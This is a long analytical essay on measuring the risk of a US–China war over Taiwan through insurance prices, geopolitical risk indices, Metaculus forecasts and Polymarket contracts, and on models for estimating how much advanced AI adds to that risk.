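Insurers have responded to the risk of war over Taiwan in large part by refusing to sell cover. Insurance Journal's *Lloyd’s Leads Insurers in Raising Rates, Cutting Taiwan Cover* (2023), a republished Reuters report, said that some insurers were excluding the island from political-violence policies in August 2023. In the report, Nick Robson of the broker Marsh said that insurers had restricted political-risk cover for both China and Taiwan since the third quarter of 2022 and were trying to reduce their total exposure. A war would produce claims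 on nearly every Taiwanese policy at once, so an insurer might refuse to sell another policy even if it thought war very unlikely.

Prices also depend on how many insurers want the business. By November 2025, new entrants were holding down premiums for political-violence cover in the Asia-Pacific region even though losses were rising, according to (Re)in Asia's *Attritional losses, excess capacity disrupt PV pricing* (2025). Low premiums there are therefore weak evidence of low risk.

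Shipping insurance prices in the Persian Gulf show how such prices might indicate risk in the Taiwan Strait. S&P Global reported that war cover for a ship in the Gulf cost around 0.25% of the ship's value before the 2026 war with Iran, and that quotes reached 1% for seven days of cover after the fighting began and 7.5% to 10% by late July. If every claim were for a total loss, a 1% premium would imply at most a 1% chance of losing the ship that week. The true chance was probably lower, because war cover has historically been profitable for insurers, according to Marcus Baker of Marsh.

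Shipping insurers can also withdraw cover quickly. During the Iran war, the mutual insurers that cover 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage gave 72 hours' notice that they were cancelling parts of their war cover. Insurers that can cancel this quickly have little reason to charge now for a war that may come in 2030. Cheap war cover for the Taiwan Strait would therefore be consistent with a high risk of war over the next decade, and a sudden jump in its price would give days or weeks of warning.

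Insurers can affect the outcome of a crisis. *The Insurance Trigger*, Meng Kit Tang's essay on a possible Chinese quarantine of Taiwan, argues that the withdrawal of war cover emptied the Gulf of tankers before any navy did, with transits falling from 138 to fewer than eight within days. The fighting nearby also gave shipowners good reason to stay away, so the loss of cover was probably only part of the cause. Still, a quarantine that frightened insurers into withdrawing cover could cut Taiwan off without China stopping many ships.

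### Counting newspaper articles

Economists who want a longer record than prices provide often use the Geopolitical Risk index, which Caldara and Iacoviello built from newspaper articles in *Measuring Geopolitical Risk* (2022). For the years since 1985, it uses six American newspapers (including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*), three British and one Canadian. A version that goes back to 1900 uses three American papers. An automated search finds the share of all articles that contain combinations such as "war" within two words of "fear" but no words such as "movie" or "sport". The index is scaled to average 100 over 1985 to 2019.

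Separate series cover threats, such as military build-ups and warnings of war, and acts, such as invasions and terrorist attacks. Caldara and Iacoviello's *Online Appendix* (2021) describes a check of 2,400 matching articles, 79% of which discussed high or rising tension. Most of the rest were false matches, such as recollections of past wars. Iacoviello and Tong reduced such errors in *The AI-GPR Index* (2026) by having a language model read and score the articles.

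The original index also has series for 44 countries and territories, including China and Taiwan. Each series is the share of articles that match the search and name the place or one of its main cities. Caldara and Iacoviello describe the result as an American perspective. An article about war in Iran that mentions Chinese oil purchases would raise the China series, even if relations between China and the United States were calm. The version built with a language model can separate some of these cases because it has series for pairs of countries, which record which country began the confrontation.

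*Geopolitical Risk Indices* (2026), a compilation of market data, puts the overall index at 168 in January 2026 and 117 in February. In February the threats series was 150 and the acts series was 84, so newspapers carried unusually many warnings but fewer reports of actual violence than average. The daily threats series reached 805 on 2 March, just after war with Iran began. For comparison, Saxo's *Geopolitical Risk Index rises to a two-decade high* puts the monthly index at 281 in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

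The index measures newspaper attention, so a reading of 805 doesn't mean that war was eight times as likely as usual, and certainly not war between the United States and China. Caldara and Iacoviello acknowledge that its high level after the attacks of 11 September 2001 may have reflected public fear more than actual danger, and that coverage depends on what else is in the news. They found a correlation of 0.87 between coverage in left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers, so political slant isn't a large problem. But newspapers of every slant can give a danger less coverage once it becomes routine. If Chinese aircraft approach Taiwan every day, the flights stop being news, even though the risk may be growing.

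Banks and asset managers have their own indexes. Goldman Sachs' Cross-Strait Risk Index counts news articles that mention tension between China and Taiwan. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the index had been rising since Donald Trump's 2024 election victory. The bank BBVA measures China–Taiwan tension separately from US–China tension, two risks that people often confuse. In late December 2025 the first measure rose after Chinese military exercises while the second stayed low, according to BBVA Research's *Big Data Geopolitics Monitor* (2025).

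The asset manager BlackRock bases its Geopolitical Risk Indicator on brokerage analysts' reports and financial news. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) lists the indicator among the proprietary alternatives to Caldara and Iacoviello's newspaper index. Brokerage reports are closer to what investors discuss with one another, so the indicator may respond sooner to a threat to chip supplies that general newspapers ignore. Both indexes measure attention, but outsiders can rebuild only the newspaper index to check a reading.

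Turning either kind of index into a probability of great-power war would require many past cases showing whether war followed a given reading. Even the series that begins in 1900 covers only a handful of such wars.

### Why did Taiwanese shares rise?

TSMC's shares in Taipei rose about 50% in 2026, according to China Money Network, while many forecasters still considered an invasion a serious possibility. Investors may have considered war unlikely. Li Fang-kuo, who chairs a Taiwanese investment advisory firm, told Reuters in 2025 that foreigners were overestimating the danger and should worry about tariffs. Dave said investors hoped TSMC's importance would lead the United States to defend Taiwan.

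Shares can rise even when investors become more afraid of war. Suppose a share would be worth $100 without the risk of war and trades at $95, a 5% discount. If AI demand doubles expected profits and growing fear of war raises the discount to 15%, the share will trade at $170. That is a 79% gain, even though the implied probability of war has tripled.

Rising fear of war may have held back TSMC's share price. Analysts' forecasts of its earnings nearly doubled in a year while its share price rose by half, so investors were paying about a quarter less for each dollar of expected earnings. Fear of war could explain a small part of that drop, but not most of it. If a war would wipe out 80% of the shares' value, explaining the whole drop would require investors' estimate of the probability of war to have risen by about 31 percentage points.

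Investors may also ignore a loss that they can't insure against. Dave thought they could either carry on as usual or stay away. Foreign ownership of TSMC has fallen to about 68%, the lowest since 2005, so some have stayed away, and the remaining shareholders set the price. Many fund managers can't easily sell, because TSMC makes up more than 15% of a leading emerging-markets index and they would risk underperforming it. Taiwanese households would probably lose their savings and income in a war whether or not they owned the shares, so selling would protect them less than it would protect foreigners.

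AI demand is the simplest explanation for the rise, and the doubled earnings forecasts support it. It is much harder to tell whether the remaining shareholders think war is unlikely or have stopped thinking about it, because they would pay nearly the full price in either case.

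## How have the estimates moved since 2022?

The Metaculus forecast of a US–China war before 2035 fell from 22% in December 2021 to 15% in November 2025, mostly because less time was left. Any forecast with a fixed deadline drifts down in this way, so telling whether forecasters changed their minds requires adjusting for the time elapsed.

### Correcting for the calendar

Converting the earlier forecast into an annual hazard, then applying that hazard to the time left at the later date, shows how far the forecast would have fallen just because less time remained. Polymarket's contract on an invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2026 cost about 7.5 cents in late April 2026 and about 4 cents in late July. The April price implies a hazard of 11.5% a year. At that rate, the price in late July, with five months to go, would have been 4.8 cents. The shorter window therefore accounts for 2.7 cents of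 the 3.5-cent fall, and news or noise accounts for the other 0.8. The July price implies a hazard of 9.6% a year, so traders' estimate of the annual risk fell by about a sixth while the price fell by almost half.

Correcting for the time remaining can also reveal a change when the forecast hasn't moved. *Preventing a US-China war as a policy priority* (Barnett, 2022) reported in June 2022 that Metaculus gave a 25% chance of an invasion before 2030. The Metaculus question by casens still showed 25% in about January 2025. If the implied hazard had stayed constant, the forecast would have fallen to 17%, because two and a half fewer years remained. Instead, the hazard rose by half, from 3.8% to 5.8% a year.

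This method uses a constant hazard as its benchmark, although a quiet year alone can lead a sensible forecaster to lower their hazard estimate slightly. Rounding also adds uncertainty, since a price of 4 cents in late July could mean anything from 3.5 to 4.5 cents, or 8% to 11% a year. Forgone interest can inflate Polymarket's prices, but the annualized effect is roughly the same at each date, so it distorts the level more than the trend.

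### The war forecast halved, then recovered

Beck reported the first reading in the table below, and a reader quoted the second in a comment on Schneider and Pradyu's essay. The other two come from archived copies of the Metaculus page. Neither archived copies nor reports from the time give a reading for 2023 or 2026.

| Date | Forecast of a US–China war before 2035 | Forecast if the first hazard had held | Annual hazard |
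|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 22% | 22% | 1.9% |
| August 2022 | 16% | 21% | 1.4% |
| December 2024 | 9% | 17% | 0.9% |
| November 2025 | 15% | 16% | 1.8% |

The first and last hazards are almost equal, but in between the hazard halved in three years and then almost doubled in eleven months.

Part of the later rise may come from new forecasters. The question had 433 forecasters in December 2024 and 575 in November 2025. In December 2024, the middle half of forecasts ran from 5% to 20%. If none of the original 433 had changed their answers and all 142 newcomers had given high ones, a simple median would have risen from 9% to about 16%. So newcomers could account for the whole rise only if nearly all of them were more worried than the original forecasters. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which would increase the newcomers' effect, but some of the original forecasters probably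 changed their minds too.

The forecast for a US–China conflict with at least 100 deaths before 2050 followed a similar path. It was 53% in August 2022, 44.5% in January 2025 according to Metaculus, and 49% in November 2025. These figures imply annual hazards of 2.8%, 2.4% and 2.8%. Only 79 people had answered the question by January 2025, and some of them presumably answered the war question too, so this isn't independent confirmation. Between the January and November 2025 readings, Donald Trump returned to office and American tariffs on Chinese goods briefly passed 100%. Those events are a plausible cause of the rise, but one reading at each end of the year isn't enough to check.

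A third series moved much more, probably for a technical reason. The median forecast on Barnett's question about the next "Great Power" war was 2045 in August 2022 and July 2035 when the question closed in April 2024. That is equivalent to the annual hazard doubling from about 3% to 6%, at a time when the hazard of a US–China war was falling. But Ukraine's rise in the military-spending rankings probably resolved the question, and forecasters could anticipate that. A similar question that defines great powers by economic output, population or a permanent seat on the UN Security Council has a median of 2045.

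### An earlier window for an invasion

In June 2022, the Metaculus forecasts that Barnett listed were 9% for an invasion before 2025, 25% before 2030 and 39% before 2035, which implies a steady annual risk of about 4%. By January 2025, the forecast for an invasion before 2035 had fallen to 34%, about what the same annual risk would produce over the remaining ten years. But forecasters now placed more of the risk before 2030. The implied annual risk was 5.8% until 2030 and 2.6% for the five years after that.

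The American claim that Xi wanted his forces ready by 2027 fits this shift well. CIA director William Burns, quoted in Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?*, made it in February 2023. A forecaster who took it as a sign of Xi's plans would raise their estimate of the risk for the late 2020s and lower it for the 2030s. The claim can't explain all of the shift, because Admiral Davidson had already pointed to 2027 before the first reading, and Taiwan elected another president from the Democratic Progressive Party between the readings.

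The move may not have lasted. If the copy of the question by casens on the secondary Metaculus site is comparable with the main one, the hazard for the years before 2028 fell from about 9% to 5% between July and November 2025.

Forecasts of an American military response to an invasion have changed much less. Barnett's post gave a 66% chance, and later Metaculus forecasts gave 65% and 62%.

### Ukraine, Pelosi and the chip controls

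Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, between the first two readings of the war question. By August the forecast was five points lower than the passage of time alone would have made it. If the invasion made forecasters more worried about a war between the United States and China, the effect had gone within six months. The Taiwan question by casens opened in May 2022, ten weeks after the invasion, so it has no earlier reading to compare.

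Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022, and China responded with large military exercises around the island. Schneider wrote that most of the Metaculus questions about war with China "barely moved" in the lead-up to the visit, and trusted them less as a result. That may be unfair, because the forecasters might have expected loud protests but no fighting, in which case they were right not to change a forecast for 2035. The 16% estimate dates from shortly after the visit, and without one from July we can't rule out a rise of a percentage point or two.

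In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Of the listed events, this one is the most directly about AI competition, but it also has the poorest forecast data around it. The next forecast on the war question came more than two years later, when the estimated annual hazard was a third lower. The estimate could have risen temporarily in between, but any lasting rise must have been smaller than the decline from other causes.

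### Exercises and the dispute with Japan

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for Japan to fight alongside an ally. The Chinese government reacted furiously. Metaculus showed a 15% chance of a US–China war in the middle of the month, and the same figure in a copy archived a few days later as the dispute deepened.

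Traders became less worried during the same weeks. Benzinga's *Will China Attack Taiwan In 2026?* (2025) tracks a Polymarket contract on a blockade of Taiwan by June 2026. The price peaked at 24% on 18 October, then fell to 17% in late November and 10% on 30 December. If traders had still seen the same daily risk as in October, the shorter time remaining would have lowered the December price only to about 18%, so most of the fall came from a lower estimate of that risk. Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in late October, which may have mattered more to traders than the quarrel with Japan.

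The December price is striking because China was holding ten hours of live-fire drills that day to rehearse a blockade. The contract's rules exclude exercises, and traders evidently didn't see this one as the start of a conflict. They reacted the same way in April 2026, when the Chinese aircraft carrier *Liaoning* sailed through the Taiwan Strait. The price of the contract on an invasion by the end of June fell from 3% to 2.2% in a day, according to *Current Market Outlook on Chinese Military Movements and Potential Invasion of Taiwan* (Miller, 2026).

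Janes, a publisher of military intelligence, instead raised its estimate of an invasion within six to twelve months from 5% to 7%, partly because Chinese forces were including more of what a blockade would require in their drills. The assessment is undated, so it can't be compared with a market price from the same week. There are also no paired estimates from shortly before and after the big exercises of 2023 and 2024.

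### Purges, the Iran war and the summits

For 2026 the best series is Polymarket's contract on an invasion by the end of that year. Benzinga gives its price in December. Project Muninn's *Recent PLA Military Activity* (2026), an automated tracker, has one from 11 April, and The Sharp Take's *Will China Invade Taiwan?* (2026) has one from later that month. The May price comes from the exchange's Ukrainian-language page, Polymarket's *Чи вторгнеться Китай на Тайвань до кінця 2026 року?*

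| Date | Price | Price if December's hazard had held | Annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2025 | 12% | 12% | 12.7% |
| 11 April 2026 | 9% | 8.8% | 13.0% |
| Late April 2026 | 7.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| Mid-May 2026 | 7.5% | 7.7% | 12.3% |
| Late July 2026 | 4% | 5.3% | 9.6% |

Several relevant events happened between the first two rows. In January Xi removed Zhang Youxia, China's most senior general. The Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2026) thought an attack unlikely with only Xi and one other man left on the commission that runs the armed forces. The war with Iran, which began on 28 February, used up American missiles that would be needed to defend Taiwan. In March US intelligence agencies assessed that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027. After these events, the April price was almost exactly what a constant hazard would predict, given the time that had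 passed. Total trading had meanwhile grown from about $2 million to $19.6 million.

The purge and the intelligence assessment should have lowered the price, and the loss of munitions should have raised it, so the effects may have cancelled out. But none of them can have been very large. Amanda Hsiao, a China analyst quoted by Improve the News, argued that the purges had in effect ruled out an invasion for at least two years, and the contract would have been nearly worthless if traders had believed that.

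One small price move fits the munitions explanation. *U.S. Military Engagement* (Miller, 2026) reported on 26 April that the price of an invasion by the end of June had risen from 2% to 2.5% in a day as concern grew about depleted American munitions stocks. The actual money traded that day was $495, and about $9,000 would have been enough to move the price by five points. Two days later the price was back at 2%. Value The Markets' *Impacts of U.S. Munitions Depletion on Taiwan and Investor Sentiment* describes the price as stable at about 2.6 cents.

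When Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, the price of the shorter contract was the same as in late April. By late July, both that price and the price of the contract that runs to the end of 2027 had fallen by more than the passage of time would explain. The longer contract fell from 17 or 18 cents in mid-May, according to copies of the Polymarket page, to 13 cents on Orrery, which lowers the implied hazard from 11.8% to 9.8% a year. Both contracts therefore suggest that the annual risk fell by about a fifth in the ten weeks after the summit. I consider this probable at most, because the longer contract had opened only in March and accounts of its April price range from 12 to 18 cents.

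The research firm Continuum Economics also lowered its estimates. It had already cut its probability of an invasion in 2027 from 20% to 10% because of the Trump administration's stance, while putting the chance of a quarantine by China's coastguard at 20%. After the May visit, it gave 5–10% for an invasion or full blockade in 2027 and 10–15% for a quarantine. It raised the quarantine estimate back to 20% later that summer, when the coastguard began making radio requests to ships near Taiwan. A single "Taiwan risk" number would have hidden the fact that the invasion and quarantine estimates moved separately.

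Francis (2026), in *Trump-Xi Meeting Prediction Market Odds At 2%*, reports that traders saw about a 2% chance of an "endorsement" on Taiwan at the meeting planned for the autumn. That market concerned diplomacy, and no dated prices for an invasion are available from before or after the meeting. Without such prices, it is also impossible to say how traders reacted to the October news that US officials thought an invasion before 2028 unlikely, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *US officials deem Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely before 2028, sources say*.

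### When officials, surveys and markets moved apart

Official warnings have changed much more than forecasts since 2022. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* collects several early ones. In 2022 Admiral Mike Gilday thought the window for an invasion could open that year or the next. In 2023 General Mike Minihan wrote in a leaked memo that he had a gut feeling the United States would be at war with China in 2025. At the height of this alarm, Metaculus forecasters gave a 9% chance of an invasion before 2025. By 2026 American officials were playing down the danger for the next year or two, while traders still put the risk at around 10% a year.

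The same review partly fills the gap in 2023 by describing a survey that year of 354 international relations experts. Their median answer was a 10–19% chance that China would use force against Taiwan within twelve months. "Force" covers much more than a full-scale invasion, so the answer doesn't contradict a crowd hazard of 4–6% a year.

Surveys and markets diverged most clearly in late 2025. The share of the Atlantic Council's respondents who expected China to try to take Taiwan by force rose from 65% to 70% in the year to December. Over the last ten weeks of that year, the market price of a contract on a blockade by June 2026 fell by more than half. Metaculus's forecast probability of an invasion before 2028 had apparently halved since July.

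These can all be reasonable. The survey covers ten years and the contracts covered less than one, so someone who thought Beijing had postponed an attack until after Taiwan's 2028 election would agree with the survey and sell the contract. Survey respondents may also have been slow to react to good news, or the survey's five-point rise may have been chance. Over the longer run, the two kinds of evidence sometimes agreed. The crowd's forecast of a US–China war rose from 9% to 15% in the same year that the survey's estimate rose.

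### Has AI news moved the odds of war?

Nothing in these series shows that AI progress has changed forecasts of war, but they could easily miss an effect. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a US–China war before 2035 at 15% and thinks that AGI would double the yearly risk for five years. If a breakthrough then raises the forecaster's probability of AGI by 2030 from 20% to 40%, the war forecast should rise by only about 1.5 percentage points. New forecasters joining could move the Metaculus median by more than that.

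The long gaps between readings also make it harder to tell what moved the estimates. The estimated annual hazard of a US–China war fell by a third between August 2022 and December 2024, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones, and by November the estimate had nearly doubled. It is unclear whether DeepSeek contributed to the rise by making forecasters fear an AI race, because the tariffs came in the same period and the estimate had fallen over the period that included ChatGPT and GPT-4.

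The talk of 2027 is a simpler explanation than AI for the shift of invasion risk towards the years before 2030. That talk was explicitly about Taiwan, and Metaculus users did not list AI among the important factors. AI could also have caused the shift, if forecasters had come to expect AGI sooner and thought it dangerous.

The Sharp Take says that AI's net effect on the price of an invasion contract was "near zero over the past year". It means AI in targeting, air defence and electronic warfare rather than AGI, and it offers no data. It also says that a declared blockade would typically be enough for the contract to pay out, but Polymarket's rules require an offensive intended to take territory. Its claim deserves little weight, although the prices don't contradict it. AI advanced quickly between December 2025 and July 2026, while the hazard of an invasion implied by the prices was flat and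 then fell. Contracts that expire within a year are also a poor test of expectations about AGI, because a trader who believes AGI will make the 2030s dangerous may still see no reason to pay more for a contract on an invasion in 2026.

The autumn of 2026 should have been the best test so far of whether competition over AI affects forecasts of war. AI systems solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November, and some well-known commentators brought forward their predicted dates for superintelligence. On 19 November a US rule took effect that requires licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply substantial computing power to Chinese companies. The rule closed a route by which Chinese laboratories had used chips they could not import. But the last dated price for an invasion is from 29 July, and the last reading of the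 2035 war question is a year old, so it is unknown whether either number moved.

Metaculus displays a timeline for each question, so someone with access to the full history could properly test whether AI events move the forecasts. They would choose the events before looking at the forecasts, then compare the change in the week after each event with the changes in ordinary weeks, leaving out weeks with a summit, a new tariff or a large military exercise. They would also compare forecasts with different deadlines, since news suggesting AGI is closer should move the forecast for 2035 more than the one for 2027, while news of landing barges or a purge should move the 2027 forecast more. Detecting an effect of one or two percentage points would still require many events.

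## How do analysts estimate what AI adds to the risk?

AI's contribution to the risk is the chance of war with advanced AI minus the chance without it. Because only one of these scenarios will occur, analysts have to estimate the difference from arguments and assumptions, and many give no number. 80,000 Hours writes only that competition in advanced AI "may increase the peril", and Rendall and colleagues describe several ways AI could lead to war but assign no probability to any of them.

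### Reasons to expect more war, or less

A government may attack because it fears what a rival will soon be able to do. Rendall and colleagues think this is most likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. But in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

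The advantage may also be too uncertain to fight over. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that armies adapt quickly, as both sides in Ukraine have done with jamming and netting against drones. Weisiger expects AGI to bring real but limited military gains, and thinks preventive war is unlikely unless leaders believe exaggerated claims about AGI. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND working paper covering three scenarios, judges the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

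AI might also weaken nuclear deterrence, though the political scientist James Fearon argues against this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He says that a disarming strike needs thousands of steps to work the first time and that nobody can rehearse it realistically, so even a superintelligent planner could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender could also add decoys, hide submarines in inland lakes or smuggle bombs past a missile shield.

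These countermeasures take time, and AI might speed up threats too much for them to keep pace. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. Navies would face a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment. Fearon also concedes that an arms race to restore deterrence would itself be dangerous. Fearon's argument is stronger for a planned first strike than for a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to fire.

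Faster weapons would leave less time to calm such a crisis. But the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that most crises escalate through misread signals, and that AGI could help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret their moves. If governments trusted these forecasts too much, however, an error might affect several decisions.

Uncertainty about relative strength can also raise or lower the risk of war. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces. Fearon thinks that if both sides suspected this, they would be less confident about attacking, which would make war slightly less likely.

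Agreements could reduce the uncertainty if governments could monitor compliance. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, notes in the collection that frontier AI depends on chips from a few suppliers and on large, visible data centres, which inspectors could track. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe reply that military and civilian AI are so alike that inspections would expose military and commercial secrets.

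Kreps and Brundage disagree even about whether faster AI progress makes war more or less likely. Kreps thinks the long, murky period before AGI is the most dangerous, so fast and visible progress would be safer. Brundage thinks speed leads companies and governments to cut corners and makes international crises likely. If AGI is expected sooner, an analyst who agrees with Kreps should therefore lower their estimate of war risk, while one who agrees with Brundage should raise it. None of the security experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed expressed confidence that they could predict the outcome.

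### Multiplying the ordinary risk

The quickest way to get a number is to take an ordinary annual hazard, h, and multiply it by an AI multiplier, m. Over a transition of T years, the probability of war is

P = 1 − exp(−m × h × T)

The table uses the 1.8% a year implied by the Metaculus forecast of a US–China war before 2035, and a transition of five years.

| AI multiplier | Annual hazard | Chance of war in five years | AI's contribution |
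|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 4.4% | −4.2 points |
| 1 | 1.8% | 8.6% | None |
| 1.5 | 2.7% | 12.6% | +4.0 points |
| 2 | 3.6% | 16.5% | +7.9 points |
| 3 | 5.4% | 23.7% | +15.1 points |

The multiplier is a judgement. For comparison, Clare's hypothesis that the risk fell by 80% after 1945 amounts to a multiplier of 0.2.

An analyst who is unsure how AI changes the risk can average over several multipliers. Suppose AI is equally likely to halve the risk, leave it unchanged or triple it. The average chance of war over five years is then 12.2%, about 40% above the baseline, even though AI has a two-in-three chance of not raising the risk. All of the increase comes from the possibility of tripling, so the estimate depends mostly on how severe the analyst makes the worst case and how likely they think it is.

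The baseline may also already include AI's effect. If Metaculus forecasters assumed that AI would raise the annual hazard by half, their 1.8% would imply a hazard of 1.2% without AI. Multiplying 1.8% by 1.5 would then count AI twice and give 2.7%, which is 2.25 times the rate without AI. This would put AI's contribution at 4.0 percentage points instead of the 2.8 that the forecasters' assumptions imply. A historical base rate avoids this problem because it predates AGI.

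Analysts can also double count when they estimate the multiplier. Suppose an analyst adds 30% to the hazard to account for leaders' fear of a rival's lead and another 30% for threats to nuclear deterrence. Multiplying 1.3 by 1.3 gives 1.69. But if leaders fear the lead mainly because it threatens their deterrent, the analyst has counted the same fear twice, and 1.3 is a better estimate.

A multiplier also assumes that AI makes existing causes of war stronger or weaker in proportion. That assumption fits a dispute over Taiwan that AI makes harder to control, but not an attack on data centres that would have no equivalent without AI. An analyst can add a separate hazard for new causes. A multiplier of 1.2 plus an extra 0.5% a year gives a 12.5% chance of war over five years, almost the same as a multiplier of 1.5 alone. If relations over Taiwan improved and the ordinary hazard halved to 0.9%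 a year, the multiplier of 1.5 would give a five-year chance of 6.5%, while the version with a separate hazard would give 7.6%, because the threat to data centres would remain.

### Adding up pathways

An analyst can list the ways a disaster might happen, estimate the probability of each and add them up, instead of choosing one multiplier. Clare did this in 2022 for the risk that rivalry between great powers would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The total was between 1% and 2% before 2100, and future weapons accounted for more than 99% of it.

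Clare thought it more likely than not that this century would bring a transformative military technology. If great powers fought, Clare put the chance that they would deploy it at 30–70%, and the chance that its deployment would cause an existential catastrophe at 0.5–25%. Without a war, the ranges were 5–30% and 0.1–15%. Multiplying Clare's 35% for a great-power war, 60% for the invention, 50% for its deployment and 0.5–25% for a resulting catastrophe gives a 0.05–2.6% chance of existential catastrophe through war, a fiftyfold range that comes entirely from the last estimate.

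In Clare's calculation, new technology makes a war deadlier but not more likely, so the 1–2% is not an estimate of what AI adds to the risk of war. Clare left out the effects of international tension short of war, including faster development of military AI, because their size was too uncertain. Several academics disliked the model, partly because it had no feedback loops through which new technology could raise or lower tension. An estimate of AI's contribution to the risk of war would need such a loop.

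Adding the probabilities of different AI-related wars can overstate the total risk, because the same war could be counted more than once. In an invented example, an analyst estimates that over five years AI creates a 1% chance of a preventive attack, a 2% chance that automated weapons turn a crisis into a war, and a 1.5% chance of a war over Taiwan driven by competition for chips. These add up to 4.5 percentage points. But if a blockade over chips led to fighting between automated ships, that war could fit both of the last two categories. If every preventive attack and chip war also counted as automated escalation, the true total would be 2 points.

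A list of routes to war also leaves out wars that AI prevents. If AI helped leaders settle a crisis over Taiwan that would otherwise have led to fighting, the analyst should subtract that war from AI's contribution. If prevented wars came to 3 points, AI's net contribution would be 1.5 points instead of 4.5. Prevented wars are easy to forget because it is much simpler to describe how a war starts than how one is avoided. The list also leaves out any routes to war that nobody has thought of, which makes the estimate too low.

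### Chains that begin with smaller wars

Experts also told Clare that the model left out regional conflicts that draw in great powers, as the Balkans did in 1914. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) starts from these conflicts, which it defines to include civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a smaller state. That definition would cover a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The paper offers two models, each a chain of terms that AI could change.

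Model A follows a particular war step by step:

P(great-power war | smaller war) = rate of smaller wars × involvement rate × escalation rate × (1 − de-escalation rate)

The involvement rate is the chance that great powers take opposing sides. The escalation rate is the chance that their involvement creates pressure towards direct fighting, and the de-escalation rate is the chance that they relieve the pressure in time.

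The left side of the equation is the probability of a great-power war given that a smaller war has already begun, but the right side mistakenly multiplies by how often smaller wars begin. The result is therefore the number of great-power wars per year that start this way. Removing that term gives the risk from one smaller war.

Suppose ten smaller wars begin each year, great powers take opposing sides in 20% of them, 5% of those produce serious pressure to fight, and diplomacy then prevents a great-power war 90% of the time. The risk of a great-power war is about 1% a year. If AI raises the first two percentages to 25% and 6% and lowers diplomacy's success rate to 85%, the risk rises to about 2.25%. Each change is modest, but together they more than double the risk because the rates are multiplied. The change in diplomacy matters most because it raises the failure rate by half, from 10% to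 15%.

However, the terms may not move independently. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that the deeper a great power's involvement, the more it may do to keep that involvement deniable, as Russia did in eastern Ukraine before 2022. If a rise in involvement to 25% lowered the escalation rate from 5% to 4%, the two changes would cancel out.

Model B describes how smaller wars worsen relations between great powers in general:

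P(great-power war | smaller war) = instability effect × baseline rate of great-power crises × crisis-to-war rate

The instability effect is a multiplier, and a value of 1 means that smaller wars make no difference. The other two terms are the number of great-power crises per year and the chance that each one leads to war. With 0.3 crises a year and a 6% chance of war in each, the baseline risk is 1.8% a year, and an instability effect of 1.2 raises it to about 2.2%.

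The instability multiplier of 1.2 covers all smaller wars, including those that would happen without AI. If those wars alone would raise the risk by 10%, AI accounts only for the change from 1.1 to 1.2, an increase of about 9%. A historical crisis rate also includes crises caused by past smaller wars, so applying the full multiplier to it counts some of them twice. Kempkey and colleagues take the crisis-to-war rate as given, although faster weapons would probably affect that rate more than any other term.

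Some analysts think advances in AI will likely draw great powers into more small wars and make escalation more common. Drones and other autonomous systems make involvement cheaper and easier to deny, and machines may act faster than diplomats can. These analysts also think it somewhat likely that de-escalation will become harder, because fabricated videos and other disinformation leave governments less able to trust what they see in a crisis. But they say the resulting increase in the risk of great-power war may be small.

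Kempkey and colleagues judge the direction of AI's effects but not their size, because the evidence can't separate the pressure to escalate from how well leaders manage it. The Cold War had dozens of proxy wars, and none led to a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The pressure to escalate may have been low, or it may have been high and leaders managed it well. Kempkey and colleagues favour the view that leaders managed a high risk, sometimes only barely, and cite 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984.

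AI's effect on the risk depends on whether great powers avoided war with each other during the Cold War because serious pressure was rare or because diplomacy was very reliable. If 5% of the wars that drew in great powers created serious pressure and diplomacy worked 90% of the time, 0.5% of those wars would lead to great-power war. If 50% created serious pressure and diplomacy worked 99% of the time, the result would also be 0.5%. The Cold War record fits both cases. If AI made diplomacy succeed five percentage points less often, the risk would rise to 0.75% in the first case (1.5 times as high) and 3% in the second (six times as high).

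The count of zero escalations from proxy wars leaves out Korea, where a smaller war drew American and Chinese troops into fighting each other. Even if there were 40 proxy wars and none escalated, the data would still be compatible with a risk of up to about 7% per war.

Kempkey and colleagues take their probability words from a British intelligence scale that links terms such as "likely" to numerical ranges. They use these words to say whether a factor such as the escalation rate will rise or fall, and warn readers not to infer that the effects are large. Someone could be 95% sure that AI will raise the escalation rate but expect it to go only from 5% to 5.1%. They also assume throughout that smaller states and armed groups will get access to capable AI, but do not forecast when.

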